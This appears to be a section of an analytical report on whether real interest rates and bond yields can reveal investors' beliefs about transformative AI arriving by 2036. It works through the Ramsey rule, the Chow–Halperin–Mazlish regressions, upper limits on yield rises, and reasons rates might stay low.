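Acemoglu's arguments about future capabilities bear on transformative AI more directly than his calculation does. His main argument is based on the difference between tasks that are easy for AI to learn and tasks that are hard. A task is easy if success is simple to measure and depends on few circumstances, as with boiling an egg or checking a user's identity. Finding the cause of a persistent cough is hard because many things could explain it and there is no large collection of confirmed diagnoses to learn from. In such cases AI has to imitate what doctors do, so Acemoglu expects it to perform about as well as the average doctor.

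He also doubts that AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, can take over whole jobs. La Nación's *Más ruido que resultados* reports his example of an X-ray technician, who handles 30 different tasks, from taking patients' histories to organising mammogram files. People switch between such tasks easily, while an agent might need separate tools for each. In 2025 he said he did not expect any current occupation to disappear within five or ten years, according to Business Today's *Don't be taken by the hype* (2025).

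These arguments are plausible for medicine and management but weaker for AI research. Much of that research is writing programs and running experiments whose results a computer can score, so it falls closer to the easy end of Acemoglu's scale. He acknowledges that AI can surpass people where results are measurable, as Google DeepMind's AlphaFold did in predicting the shapes of proteins. Choosing which experiments to run is harder to score, so his arguments still apply to that part of the work.

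According to MIT News, he said in 2026 that AI progress had accelerated around the turn of the year, with agents much better at coding and other simple cognitive tasks. Inc. Russia reports that models have advanced faster than he expected, but that he stands by his forecast because few applications are easy for firms to adopt. Slow adoption is a good defence of a forecast about productivity, but much weaker evidence that capable systems will not exist by 2036.

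In the interview *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse* (Lichtenberg, 2026), Acemoglu said that huge productivity gains from automation would require "something close to AGI", meaning AI that can do essentially all human tasks, and that he doubts AGI will arrive soon. His low productivity forecast thus depends on his doubts about AGI, so using it as evidence that AGI is far off would be circular. His doubts deserve some weight as expert opinion, but they come from his view of what AI models can do, not from macroeconomic data.

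## Why expecting transformative AI should raise real interest rates

Real interest rates can react to AI years before productivity does, because every loan trades spending now against spending later. People have little reason to save if they expect to be much richer in ten years, and none if they expect to be dead. If enough savers expect either, they lend less and real interest rates rise. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish turned this reasoning into a forecasting method in a January 2023 post. Their paper *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, from November 2023, added regressions on bond yields and growth forecasts. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?*, cite a 2026 version of the paper with the same theoretical claim.

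### The Ramsey rule

Suppose a person consumes c₁ this year and c₂ next year, and counts next year's satisfaction at a fraction β of this year's. Saving one unit of consumption now brings 1 + r units next year, where r is the real interest rate. The cost of saving that unit is u′(c₁), the marginal utility of consumption this year, meaning the value of one more unit. The benefit is β(1 + r)u′(c₂). If the person has already chosen the best amount to save, shifting another unit in either direction brings no gain, so cost and benefit are equal:

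u′(c₁) = β × (1 + r) × u′(c₂)

Economists call this the Euler equation. They usually assume that marginal utility is c^(−γ), so it falls by about γ percent when consumption rises by 1 percent. The equation then becomes

1 + r = (1/β) × (c₂/c₁)^γ

Taking logarithms, with ρ for −ln β and g for the growth rate of consumption, gives approximately

r = ρ + γg

This is the Ramsey rule. The real interest rate equals impatience, ρ, plus consumption growth times γ, which measures how strongly people want to smooth their consumption over time. (The 2023 post writes σ for γ, while the paper uses σ for its inverse.)

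An individual takes the real interest rate, r, as given and decides how much to save, but in the economy as a whole it is largely r that adjusts. If everyone learns that they will be much richer next year, they will want to spend more today, but firms cannot suddenly produce much more. The interest rate therefore has to rise until people want to buy only as much as firms can produce. Chow and his co-authors make the same simplification by holding the path of consumption fixed.

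In Chow and colleagues' baseline case, ρ is 1 percent, γ is 1 and everyone knows the growth rate with certainty. Growth of 2 percent then gives a real rate of 3 percent, and growth of 30 percent gives 31 percent. When γ is 1, an extra unit of consumption is worth only 1/1.3, or 77 percent, as much to someone who has become 30 percent richer, so a lender wants 30 percent more back, plus 1 percent for waiting. Real rates in their data never exceeded 5 percent.

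The result depends heavily on γ, for which economists commonly use values between 0.5 and 5. With growth of 30 percent, the rule gives a real interest rate of 16 percent if γ is 0.5 and 151 percent if γ is 5. But values near 5 fit normal times badly. With γ at 5, the rule gives a rate of 11 percent for an economy growing 2 percent a year, more than twice the highest rate in the data.

The rule also applies to longer loans, with g as average growth over the life of the loan. Suppose investors knew that consumption would grow by 2 percent a year for nine years and by 30 percent a year after that. In the baseline case, a ten-year bond would yield about 5.5 percent and a thirty-year bond about 22 percent.

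Uncertainty lowers these numbers. If growth follows a bell curve (more exactly, if consumption growth is lognormal), the rule becomes

r = ρ + γg − ½γ² × variance of growth

The last term is negative because people save to protect themselves against futures in which they are poor, when they would value extra consumption most. If growth has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the term subtracts half a percentage point when γ is 1 but 12.5 points when γ is 5. News that raises expected growth can therefore lower the interest rate if it also makes growth uncertain enough.

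Chow and colleagues find much the same link in models where people cannot insure against losing their income and in models with overlapping generations. In all of these models, the link requires growth to lower the marginal utility of consumption. Chow and colleagues describe special cases in which growth does not do this, such as when people care only about how much they have relative to others.

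Borrowers can also push rates up. In March 2026 Halperin told Macro Musings that technology companies' demand for capital was probably already raising interest rates, and mentioned a bond of about $27 billion from Meta. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) relies on this channel when it uses interest rates to argue that investors consider such AI improbable by 2043. It predicts high rates because the world would invest heavily in semiconductors, electricity and whatever AI helps to produce. Savers who want to lend less and firms that want to borrow more both raise the rate, so we could not tell from a high rate alone which group expects the boom.

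### Extinction risk

To include the risk of extinction, multiply next year's satisfaction by S, the probability of surviving until then:

u′(c₁) = β × S × (1 + r) × u′(c₂)

The Ramsey rule keeps its form, but ρ is now −ln β − ln S. For small risks, each percentage point of yearly extinction risk adds about one point to the interest rate. A 20 percent chance of extinction spread evenly over the next ten years would add only 2.2 points to a ten-year rate. The risk would have to be about 22 percent every year to raise the rate as much as a jump in growth from 2 to 30 percent does.

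Expecting faster growth and expecting extinction therefore both raise real interest rates. This is the main reason the authors prefer interest rates to share prices, since extinction would make shares worthless. Fear of a disaster that leaves survivors can instead lower rates. For example, a war that destroyed half of all wealth would make the remaining savings more valuable to those still alive, so fear of it can lead people to save more.

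There is almost no direct evidence on how extinction risk affects interest rates. Chow and colleagues rely instead on studies of individuals whose life expectancy changed:

- In Malawi, the arrival of a new AIDS therapy raised life expectancy, and people saved more and spent more on education.
- In an experiment, also in Malawi, researchers corrected people's overly pessimistic beliefs about how long they would live. Those people then invested more in farming and livestock.
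- People who learned early that they carry the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life to around 60 years, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college.
- In the United States, people who are pessimistic about their own survival save less, even after accounting for risk preferences, cognitive ability and social background.

These studies support the idea that people invest less in a future they may not see, but they are less informative about the size of the effect on interest rates. People who expect to live longer also have more years of old age to pay for, a motive for saving that has no counterpart in the case of extinction. On the other hand, people who expect to die young may still save for their children, but they would have no heirs to save for if they expected everyone to die. The authors also note that lower saving by some individuals need not raise rates for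 the whole economy.

Fear of nuclear war would be a closer comparison, but the authors' two accounts of that research conflict. The 2023 post says that people who saw a higher risk of nuclear war saved less. The paper mostly reports the opposite, citing a 1990 survey of 431 Americans and data on national saving over the Cold War, although a comparison of 19 countries in the 1980s suggests less saving. The extinction half of the argument therefore depends mainly on theory.

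### Bond yields and later growth

Evidence on growth is easier to collect. In their simplest test, Chow and colleagues compare the real yield on inflation-linked government bonds on the last trading day of each year with average GDP growth over the following 10, 15 or 20 years. The data start in 1985 for the United Kingdom, 1991 for Canada, 1995 for Australia and 1999 for the United States, and end in 2022. Higher yields tended to precede higher growth. On the line they fit to the ten-year data, the American yield of 1.6 percent at the end of 2022 corresponds to expected growth of 2.6 percent a year, and the British yield of −0.2 percent corresponds to 0.7 percent.

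This comparison contains less information than the number of points suggests. The ten-year chart has about 80 points if the authors used every year-end that has ten years of growth after it. But growth from 2000 to 2009 and growth from 2001 to 2010 share nine of their ten years. The four countries together supply only ten decades that don't overlap within a country, and many of these coincide across countries, so the same recessions appear in several of them. The authors acknowledge both problems and present the charts as correlations without formal tests.

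The charts also cover a narrow range of growth rates. Over a decade, rich countries have grown by a few percent a year at most, so no case resembles a take-off. Extending the fitted line to 30 percent growth would imply a yield above 25 percent, but the relationship might not stay linear that far. The authors say they take the line "far too seriously" when they use it to infer growth forecasts from yields.

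A second set of charts compares nominal rates with later nominal GDP growth for 39 countries since 1954. The relationship is again positive, but the authors consider it much weaker evidence because inflation affects both quantities and can hide real growth.

### Growth forecasts from 89 countries

A better test uses what people expected at the time. Consensus Economics, a survey firm, asks professional forecasters for their ten-year predictions of growth and inflation. Chow and colleagues use its surveys from 89 countries over about 30 years and measure real rates in two ways. One is the yield on inflation-linked bonds, available for 14 countries. The other is the yield on ordinary ten-year bonds minus forecast inflation. This second measure is less precise but covers many more countries. They subtract an estimate of the risk that the government defaults from both.

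The table shows how many percentage points higher the real rate was, or how many more points it rose, for each additional percentage point of expected growth. This number equals γ if the assumptions of the Ramsey rule hold and nothing else drives both the real rate and expected growth.

| Comparison | Inflation-linked yield and GDP growth | Inflation-linked yield and consumption growth | Ordinary yield minus inflation, and GDP growth | Ordinary yield minus inflation, and consumption growth |
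|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levels | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Changes between consecutive surveys | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.23 |
| Changes over two years | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| Changes over five years | 0.40 | 0.63 | 0.89 | 0.82 |

All the estimates are positive, and all but one are statistically significant at the 5 percent level. The authors trust the estimates based on changes more than those based on levels, because an error in measuring a country's default risk matters less if it stays constant. The estimates based on changes average 0.53. If that figure also held for transformative AI, a rise in expected growth from 2 to 30 percent would add about 15 percentage points to real rates, roughly half as much as in the baseline case but still a very large increase.

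That step is also an extrapolation. The authors exclude periods of turmoil by dropping observations in which expected growth changed by more than half a percentage point between consecutive surveys. The estimates in the second row are therefore based only on small revisions, whereas investors who came to expect explosive growth would revise their forecasts by 28 points.

Expected growth also explains little of the movement in real rates. It accounts for between 1 and 10 percent of the variation in the regressions on changes, and the authors concede that the Ramsey rule is unlikely to be the full story. The rule also performs poorly when applied literally to the level of rates. Britain sold a fifty-year real bond at −2.4 percent in autumn 2021, which in the baseline case would imply that investors expected consumption to shrink by 3.4 percent a year for half a century. Rates might still reveal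 an expected change large enough to outweigh all other influences, but a difference of one or two percentage points could have many other causes.

Regressions on forecasts also do not establish that expected growth causes higher rates. News of a coming recovery, for example, might make forecasters raise their growth predictions and also make investors expect the central bank to raise rates. The authors therefore planned a further test using patent data from Kogan and co-authors, who estimate each patent's value from how the owner's share price reacts. A burst of valuable patents should raise expected growth for reasons unrelated to central banks, so a rise in real rates afterwards would be better evidence of causation. The November 2023 draft states that real rates do rise, but it marks the section as in progress and gives no estimates. The abstract of the December 2024 version, which a blog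 reposted under the title *Transformative AI, existential risk, and real interest rates* (2025), again claims a causal effect but bases the claim on the cross-country data and does not mention patents.

### Why other studies find a weaker link

Some research on long historical series finds little connection between growth and real rates, and the economist Tyler Cowen has proposed a law that "all propositions about real interest rates are wrong". Chow and his co-authors blame much of the problem on measurement. Inflation-linked bonds are recent (the United States first issued them in 1997), so historical studies have to subtract an estimate of expected inflation from the yields on ordinary bonds. They usually base the estimate on past inflation, which can differ from what people expect. In September 2023, American inflation over the previous year was 3.7 percent, but professional forecasters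 expected only 2.7 percent for the year ahead. A study that used past inflation would have put the real rate one percentage point too low, and errors of that size can easily hide the effect of small changes in growth.

Default risk causes similar errors. One well-known series shows real rates jumping during the Napoleonic wars, but the jump may just reflect lenders' fear that governments would not repay them.

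The paper's other explanation is that the link between growth and real interest rates reverses over short periods. When a central bank raises interest rates, prices and wages don't adjust at once, so real rates rise, spending falls and growth slows. High rates then coincide with low growth. Over ten years or more, prices have time to adjust, and higher expected growth should raise real rates. A study that mixes short and long periods could find no relationship even if both effects are strong.

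Federal Reserve officials disagree about whether AI will raise or lower rates. Christensen and Rudebusch quote Michael Barr, a Fed governor, who argued in February 2026 that companies would invest more and that households, expecting higher wages, would save less. Barr had already raised his estimate of the natural rate, the real short-term rate expected once temporary shocks have passed. Fed chair Kevin Warsh and former governor Stephen Miran argue instead that AI lowers costs and inflation, which would let the Fed keep real rates lower for some time. Much of the disagreement is about timing. Rates have to rise if households start spending their future wealth before firms can produce more, but the Fed can cut rates if production grows first.

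The explanations based on measurement and horizon are plausible, and using direct forecasts is an improvement. But restricting the data to inflation-linked bonds leaves a short period in which much else was changing. Real rates fell for most of that period, and Christensen and Rudebusch list ageing populations, cheaper capital goods and heavy saving in emerging economies as causes alongside slower productivity growth. When growth and rates decline together for different reasons, they are correlated even if neither affects the other. Regressions on changes reduce this problem but do not remove it. Estimates of the American natural rate have also risen by about a percentage point since 2020, and Christensen and Rudebusch could not explain most of that rise with news about AI, government budgets or monetary policy.

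### Long timelines or mispriced bonds

The thirty-year American real rate averaged 0.7 percent over 2022 and stood at 1.6 percent at the end of that year. Chow and colleagues draw two conclusions from this. The stronger is that markets reject the "shortest possible timelines of 0-10 years". The weaker is that investors do not consider explosive growth or a higher risk of extinction very likely within 30 to 50 years. The post dates from January 2023, so even the stronger conclusion extends only to January 2033 and does not cover the whole period to 2036.

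The authors think it more likely that the market is right than that long-term bonds are overpriced, because they regard efficient markets as a reasonable starting assumption. If investors with enough money knew that transformative AI was near, they could profit by betting on higher rates, and their trades would push rates up until the profit disappeared. They would not have to be a majority, since investors' views affect market prices roughly in proportion to their wealth.

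To make this bet, an investor can borrow long-term inflation-linked bonds, sell them and buy them back once their price has fallen. Suppose a bond makes a single payment in thirty years. At a real yield of 1.6 percent, it costs 62 cents for each dollar of that payment in today's money. If the yield rises to 3.6 percent, the price drops to 35 cents, a fall of 44 percent. The investor can profit before transformative AI arrives, but only if other investors come to expect it while there is still time to enjoy the money.

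Borrowing at a low rate is another way to act on the same belief, and it works even if other investors never come to share it. Someone who borrows for thirty years at 1.6 percent can repay the loan from a much larger income if growth is explosive, and won't have to repay it if humanity dies out. The authors suggest that philanthropists who expect AI soon could borrow this way and spend the money on AI safety now. The obstacle is finding someone willing to lend for that long.

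Chow and his co-authors call their argument the best existing "outside view" evidence on when transformative AI will arrive, meaning evidence that doesn't depend on the details of the technology, but they describe it as only one model in a mixture that a forecaster should consider. The paper is more cautious than the post and concludes that watching real interest rates is a promising way to forecast AI. On Macro Musings, Halperin said that rates are evidence against something like 30 percent growth arriving soon, and that even 10 percent growth would raise them a lot. He thought 5 percent growth would be astounding but hard to detect in interest rates. He also said that long-term rates had already risen by around 3.5 percentage points since the depths of the pandemic, probably because of monetary policy and the fight against inflation.

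## Whether real interest rates can reveal a ten percent chance

Investors who were certain of explosive growth would push real interest rates far above anything in the historical data. But anyone using rates to argue that transformative AI has less than a 10 percent chance by 2036 must be able to detect a much weaker belief. A belief among investors that the chance was 10 percent could add at most about 1 percentage point to the yield on a ten-year bond, and real rates have often moved by more than that for reasons unrelated to AI.

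### The most a yield can rise

The price of an inflation-linked bond that makes a single payment in T years is proportional to investors' expected marginal utility at maturity, which is how much they expect to value an extra unit of consumption then. Andrews and Farboodi use this relation to show that extinction and unlimited abundance have the same effect on the price, because after either event an extra unit of consumption is worth nothing to anyone.

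Suppose investors give a probability p to transformative AI arriving before the bond matures, and expect it to reduce marginal utility to zero. If they expect the same as before in all other cases, the payment keeps its value with probability 1 − p, so

price with a chance of AI = (1 − p) × price without it

With continuous compounding, a price falls by the factor e^(−xT) when the yield rises by x. Setting this factor equal to 1 − p gives

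rise in yield = −ln(1 − p) ÷ T

For a 10 percent chance and a ten-year bond, this is 0.105 ÷ 10, or 1.05 percentage points.

| Probability of arrival before maturity | Largest rise, ten-year bond | Largest rise, thirty-year bond |
|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 0.51 points | 0.17 points |
| 10 percent | 1.05 points | 0.35 points |
| 20 percent | 2.23 points | 0.74 points |
| 30 percent | 3.57 points | 1.19 points |
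| 50 percent | 6.93 points | 2.31 points |

These are upper limits because marginal utility cannot fall below zero. Once people are so rich that extra money hardly matters to them, faster growth barely changes the price.

Putting average growth into the Ramsey rule, which links the real rate to consumption growth, overstates how much a small chance of transformative AI would raise real rates. A 10 percent chance of 30 percent growth and a 90 percent chance of 2 percent growth gives average growth of 4.8 percent. With γ at 1, using that average in the rule would raise real rates by 2.8 points. But the ten-year yield would rise by only 0.96 points, even if the boom began at once. Bond prices depend on average marginal utility, not average growth, and nearly all of that marginal utility comes from the cases in which AI does not arrive and people still value extra money.

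The thirty-year bond has a smaller limit for the same probability because the loss of value is spread over three times as many years. But it also covers arrivals after 2036. If investors expect a 10 percent chance in each decade, the chance over thirty years is 27 percent, and this bond's limit is also 1.05 points.

### Late arrival

A boom that begins shortly before the bond matures leaves people little time to become rich. Two years of 30 percent growth raise consumption by 69 percent. If γ is 1, this lowers marginal utility by 41 percent, and ordinary growth would have lowered it by about 4 percent. A 10 percent chance of a boom that starts in 2034 therefore adds only about 0.4 points to the yield on a bond maturing in 2036.

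If the boom is equally likely to start at any time during the decade, a 10 percent chance adds 0.64 points. With γ at 2, marginal utility falls faster and the rise is about 0.8 points. Extinction, by contrast, makes the payment worthless even if it happens the day before the bond matures.

Under the capability definition, the yield on a ten-year bond may not reflect transformative AI at all. Suppose again that a laboratory finishes a capable system in 2035 and growth takes off in 2039. A bond that matures in 2036 pays out before anyone is richer, so its yield need not change even if investors foresee all of this. A 10 percent chance of this scenario would raise the thirty-year yield, but by at most 0.35 percentage points. Chow and colleagues avoid this problem by counting only two outcomes as transformative AI: growth above 30 percent a year and human extinction.

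The limit is also not a prediction of what would happen. According to the abstract on Marginal Revolution, AI slightly lowers yields at every maturity in Maresca's model, even if firms adopt it very quickly.

### What the simulations imply

Chow and colleagues calculated how much various beliefs about AI should have raised the thirty-year real rate at the start of 2023. In their model, the economy grows by 1.8 percent a year until transformative AI arrives. There is then a 15 percent chance that humanity dies out and an 85 percent chance that growth jumps to 30 percent. The yearly chance of arrival rises over time in the first three cases below and stays constant in the last two.

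The table compares their results with the limit. The middle columns and the last column are calculations from their assumptions. The limits are slightly higher than the formula above gives because they use annual compounding to match the simulated rates.

| Assumed chance of arrival | Chance within ten years | Chance within thirty years | Simulated rise in the thirty-year rate | Limit | Rate without AI that would fit the observed 1.6 percent |
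|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent by 2043 | 4 percent | 16 percent | 0.5 points | 0.6 points | 1.1 percent |
| 20 percent by 2043 | 8 percent | 31 percent | 1.1 points | 1.3 points | 0.5 percent |
| 45 percent by 2043 | 21 percent | 63 percent | 3.1 points | 3.5 points | −1.5 percent |
| 50 percent by 2032 | 50 percent | 88 percent | 6.5 points | 7.4 points | −4.9 percent |
| 50 percent by 2027 | 75 percent | 98 percent | 13.0 points | 15.3 points | −11.4 percent |

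The simulated rises are close to the limit because most of the booms begin long before the thirty-year bond matures. The chance of extinction makes little difference to the thirty-year rate. In the 45 percent case, which is based on Cotra's forecast, the model's rate is 5.8 percent if AI never causes extinction and 6.3 percent if it always does.

The last column shows what the thirty-year real rate without AI would have had to be for investors to hold each belief. If investors in late 2022 had expected a 50 percent chance by 2032, that rate would have had to be −4.9 percent, which is hard to believe. The 45 percent case requires −1.5 percent, about a percentage point below the American thirty-year rate at the start of 2022, when interest rates were still close to their pandemic lows. That is unlikely, though not impossible, since Britain had sold its fifty-year bond at −2.4 percent only months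 earlier.

The first two rows require rates of 1.1 and 0.5 percent, which would have been unremarkable. Chow and colleagues conclude that markets did not expect any timeline as short as Cotra's or shorter, and their numbers support this reasonably well. But the observed rate could not rule out an 8 percent chance within ten years, which is the row closest to the 10 percent question.

These results also depend on investors' other expectations. If there is a 20 percent chance by 2053 that growth stops for good, the rise in interest rates in the 45 percent case shrinks from about 3 percentage points to 2.1. If γ is 1, marginal utility would be about 71 percent higher after thirty years without growth than after thirty years of 1.8 percent growth. A 14 percent chance that growth stops immediately would therefore cancel the effect of a 10 percent chance of transformative AI on a thirty-year bond.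 For a ten-year bond, the chance that growth stops would have to be about 50 percent.

### Uncertainty about the rate without AI

Detecting a signal of 1 percentage point in a bond yield requires knowing what the yield would be if investors ignored transformative AI. The simulation doesn't estimate this baseline well. With no chance of transformative AI, the model gives a real rate of 2.8 percent at every maturity. The observed thirty-year rate was 1.6 percent, which the model could match only with a negative probability of transformative AI.

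Chow and colleagues reply that such models are known to overpredict the level of real rates, and that adding features such as precautionary saving would lower the prediction. They consider the 3-point difference between the results with and without AI more informative. Relying on this difference is reasonable when comparing two timelines within the model, but investors trade at only one rate, and nobody observes the rate they would have accepted without AI. An error of 1.2 points in the baseline is larger than the most a 10 percent chance of transformative AI could add to a ten-year yield.

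Using past rates as the baseline does not solve the problem. In 2022 the thirty-year real rate rose from −0.4 to 1.6 percent, and the ten-year rate rose even faster, from below −1 percent in March to 1.6 percent in December. For AI to have caused the rise in the thirty-year rate, investors would have had to raise their probability of transformative AI within thirty years from zero to at least 45 percent in a single year. Chow and colleagues think it much more plausible that inflation, the war in Ukraine and tighter monetary policy caused the rise.

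Economists try to remove such disturbances by estimating the natural rate, or r*. Christensen and Rudebusch compare several kinds of estimates:

- Surveys ask professional forecasters for their long-run predictions of the federal funds rate (the Fed's short-term policy rate) and of inflation. The difference between the two fell by just over 2 points before the pandemic and rose by 1 point between 2020 and 2025.
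- The long-run projections of Federal Reserve policymakers show a similar fall and rise.
- Statistical models of the economy infer the rate from inflation, bond returns and surveys. One recent study of this kind finds that r* has risen by slightly more than 1 point, and that the rise is statistically significant.
- Finance models start from bond prices and remove the extra yield that investors want for holding long bonds. Some also remove the extra yield for holding bonds that are harder to sell. What remains is the average real short rate that investors expect between five and ten years from now. The median of four such models reached its low in 2021 and had risen by a little over a point by the end of 2025.

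The estimates from these methods are more consistent in direction than in level. The four finance models differ by about a percentage point, although they all use prices of American inflation-linked bonds, and each estimate is itself uncertain. Economists using different but reasonable models could therefore disagree about the same bond market on the same day by as much as the largest effect of a 10 percent chance of transformative AI on a ten-year bond.

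Other forces, such as government borrowing, can easily change real rates by the same amount. Christensen and Rudebusch cite an estimate by the economist Thomas Laubach that long-term real rates rise by about 0.25 points when the projected deficit rises by 1 percent of GDP. By that estimate, an increase in projected deficits of about 4 percent of GDP would raise rates as much as a 10 percent chance of transformative AI could raise the ten-year yield. An increase of only 1.4 percent of GDP would match the thirty-year limit of 0.35 points.

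The rise in r* since 2020 is about as large as the signal that sceptics say is missing. If investors came to expect a 1 percent chance of extinction or sudden abundance each year, the real short rate would rise by about 1 percentage point. Over ten years, those chances add up to nearly 10 percent. This match is not good evidence that AI caused the rise, because the rise began before ChatGPT was released and came mostly between 2021 and 2023. But most of it is still unexplained, so nobody can confidently subtract it to find out what investors think about AI.

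Comparisons with earlier decades have the same weakness. *AI, Productivity, and Rates* (Klein, 2026) compares the real yields of August 2026 with those of the 1990s. Real yields were already well above the 2026 level before that decade's productivity boom, and they rose further during it, when output per hour grew by 3.6 percent a year. Klein concludes that today's real rates are too low if a similar boom is coming. The comparison is evidence that investors do not expect even a repeat of the 1990s, unless other forces have lowered the baseline since then. Ageing populations probably have, but economists do not know exactly by how much.

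The chance of transformative AI inferred from a real yield depends heavily on what the yield would be without AI. Suppose the thirty-year real yield is 2.5 percent. If it would also be 2.5 percent without AI, it gives no sign that investors expect transformative AI. If it would be 2 percent without AI, and AI accounts for the whole difference, investors must see at least a 14 percent chance within thirty years. Under the same assumption, if it would be 1.5 percent without AI, they must see at least a 26 percent chance.

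### Which probabilities can be excluded

Suppose economists can estimate the rate without AI with a standard error of 1 point, so that about two thirds of their estimates fall within 1 point of the true value. This is a judgement, but it fits the differences between models and the size of the unexplained movements. If errors follow a bell curve and the observed yield is exactly equal to the estimate, the likelihood ratio between "investors see no chance" and "investors see a chance that raises yields by d points" is

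likelihood ratio = e^(d²/2)

For a 10 percent chance, d is at most 1.05 on the ten-year bond, which gives a ratio of about 1.7. The ratio would be about 9 if the standard error were half a point, but only 1.15 if it were 2 points.

The table extends this calculation to other probabilities. The second column uses the ten-year limit. The third assumes that a boom is equally likely to start at any time during the decade. The fourth uses a thirty-year bond and assumes that investors expect the same chance of a boom in each of the three decades. The last two columns use a γ of 1 and leave out extinction.

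| Chance investors see by 2036 | Ratio at the ten-year limit | Ratio for a ten-year bond, boom at any time | Ratio for a thirty-year bond, same chance each decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 1.1 | 1.05 | 1.1 |
| 10 percent | 1.7 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| 20 percent | 12 | 2.4 | 6 |
| 30 percent | about 600 | 9 | about 100 |
| 50 percent | over a million | about 1,100 | over a million |

The largest ratios should not be taken literally, since large errors are more common in economics than a bell curve implies, but their order of magnitude is still informative. If the standard theory of interest rates is right, a yield close to the estimated baseline practically rules out that investors see a 50 percent chance of transformative AI by 2036, and makes 30 percent unlikely. It is moderate evidence against 20 percent, particularly if such investors would also expect a large further chance afterwards.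 It cannot distinguish 10 percent from 5 percent or from zero.

A yield above the estimated baseline would give sceptics less support. If the ten-year yield were 1 percentage point above that baseline, the limit would favour a 10 percent chance over no chance by about 1.65 to 1. An unexplained rise as large as the rise in r* since 2020 is therefore enough to reverse the result.

These ratios concern what investors believe. Inferring the probability of transformative AI from them also requires knowing how confident investors would be if it were coming. Suppose they would assign it a 10 percent chance if it were going to arrive by 2036 and no chance otherwise. Even then, a yield equal to the baseline would lower a starting probability of 20 percent only to about 13 percent. If investors would instead assign it a 50 percent chance whenever it was coming, the same yield would lower the probability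 to nearly zero. Sceptics who rely on interest rates therefore have to argue that investors would be quite confident by now if transformative AI were coming, not just that some of them would have noticed.

Rates can be more useful to a forecaster who adopts the market's probability, because they rule out high values. Suppose this forecaster initially thinks it equally likely that investors see a 0, 5, 10, 20, 30 or 50 percent chance by 2036, which averages 19 percent. Under the assumptions in the third column of the table, a ten-year yield equal to the estimated baseline lowers the average to 7.5 percent. A yield 1 percentage point above the baseline lowers it only to 13 percent. An error of 1 point in the baseline can therefore determine whether interest rates support a probability below 10 percent.

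## Reasons rates could stay low although investors expect transformative AI

Real interest rates are evidence of investors' beliefs about transformative AI only if people who expect it also expect to value money less once it arrives, and if their decisions move bond yields. Economists have questioned both assumptions. An objection is most damaging if it implies that rates would look ordinary however confident investors were. If it implies only a smaller effect on rates, a strong belief would still show in yields.

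### Spending that stays valuable

The Ramsey rule links growth to interest rates only because richer people value extra consumption less. Chow and colleagues cite a 2023 paper by the economist Philip Trammell, in which consumption grows without limit but marginal utility stays high forever, because new goods give people more to spend their larger incomes on.

A simple version shows how many new goods this takes. Suppose people spread their spending evenly over all available goods, and marginal utility depends on how much they spend on each. If the number of goods grows at rate n, spending per good grows at g − n, so

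r = ρ + γ(g − n)

With ρ at 1 percent, γ at 1 and consumption growth of 30 percent a year, the real rate is 31 percent without new goods. The rate falls to 16 percent if the number of goods grows by 15 percent a year, and to 1 percent if it grows by 30 percent. New goods therefore cancel the whole rise in the real rate only if their number grows as fast as consumption. This probably hasn't happened in the past, since real rates have tended to be higher when forecasters expected faster growth. AI might change this, for example by producing treatments that add decades of healthy life and are worth saving for.

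In a related objection posted on Tyler Cowen's blog Marginal Revolution in January 2025, Nicholas Decker notes that televisions have become better as well as cheaper. He argues that if AI improves goods while their prices stay the same, a dollar will buy more satisfaction later than it does now. People would then save more, which would lower interest rates, so falling rates could be a sign that AGI is coming.

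For inflation-linked bonds, Decker's objection holds only if statisticians miss the improvement in quality. If they count better quality as a lower price, the bond pays fewer dollars and the lender gains nothing extra. The objection also holds only if γ is below 1. If doubling the quality of goods is as good as doubling their quantity, a doubling of quality changes the value of a future dollar by a factor of 2^(1−γ). The value rises by 41 percent when γ is 0.5, stays the same when γ is 1 and halves when γ is 2. Most values of γ that economists use are too high for Decker's conclusion, but the estimates that Chow and his co-authors get from regressions on changes average 0.53.

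People may also care about how much they have compared with others. In the extreme case that Chow and colleagues describe, satisfaction depends only on the difference between a person's own consumption and the average. Growth that lifts everyone equally leaves that difference unchanged, so it gives nobody a reason to save less. But if people compare themselves with 90 percent of average consumption, the typical difference is a tenth of consumption, which grows as fast as consumption itself, so the Ramsey rule holds in full. The objection therefore succeeds only if people get no satisfaction from a higher standard of living that everyone shares.

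### Saving against a bad outcome

AI could make the future richer on average but also less certain. In the Ramsey rule, uncertainty lowers the real rate by ½γ² times the variance of growth. Suppose γ is 2 and investors raise their growth forecast from 2 to 5 percent, which by itself adds 6 points to the real rate. A standard deviation of 17 percentage points in next year's growth would cancel the increase, because the variance would be about 0.03, and ½ × 4 × 0.03 is 0.06.

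That is a lot of uncertainty about a single year, but much less is enough to offset higher expected growth on a long bond. If investors are unsure about average growth over the bond's life, the errors accumulate, and the term becomes ½γ² × years × variance of average growth. On a ten-year bond, a standard deviation of 5.5 points is enough to cancel the effect of the higher growth forecast on the rate. An investor with this belief would put the chance that consumption shrinks over the decade at 18 percent. If expected growth rose from 2 to 30 percent, it would take a standard deviation of about 17 points to cancel the effect on the same bond.

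A bell curve may describe beliefs about AI poorly, since people could expect either abundance or ruin. With γ at 2, marginal utility quadruples if consumption halves. A 3.3 percent chance of halving would therefore cancel the effect on interest rates of a 10 percent chance that everyone becomes so rich that extra money is worthless. Cancelling the effect of a 50 percent chance of such abundance would take a 17 percent chance of halving. With γ at 1, the two probabilities have to be equal. Low rates are thus easily consistent with a weak belief in transformative AI, but they are consistent with a strong one only if investors also see a substantial danger of becoming much poorer.

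The asset manager PIMCO thinks households face a realistic risk of losing jobs to AI, which gives them reason to build up savings. It contrasts this with the technology boom of the late 1990s, which raised incomes widely. Andrews and Farboodi use a simple model to interpret yields around AI releases and find that changes in uncertainty play little role. But their model has one representative household, so it cannot represent the risk that some people lose their jobs while others grow rich.

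### Gains that go to a few

If AI makes only some households rich, average growth is a poor guide to the prospects of the people who buy safe bonds. The safe rate therefore falls in Maresca's 2026 model, while the extra return on shares rises from 6 to more than 20 percent, according to the abstract on Marginal Revolution. Blockworks' newsletter *AI could send interest rates higher* quotes his explanation that people who live on wages and cannot invest in risky assets save more "in a desperate bid to preserve purchasing power", which pushes down the safe rate.

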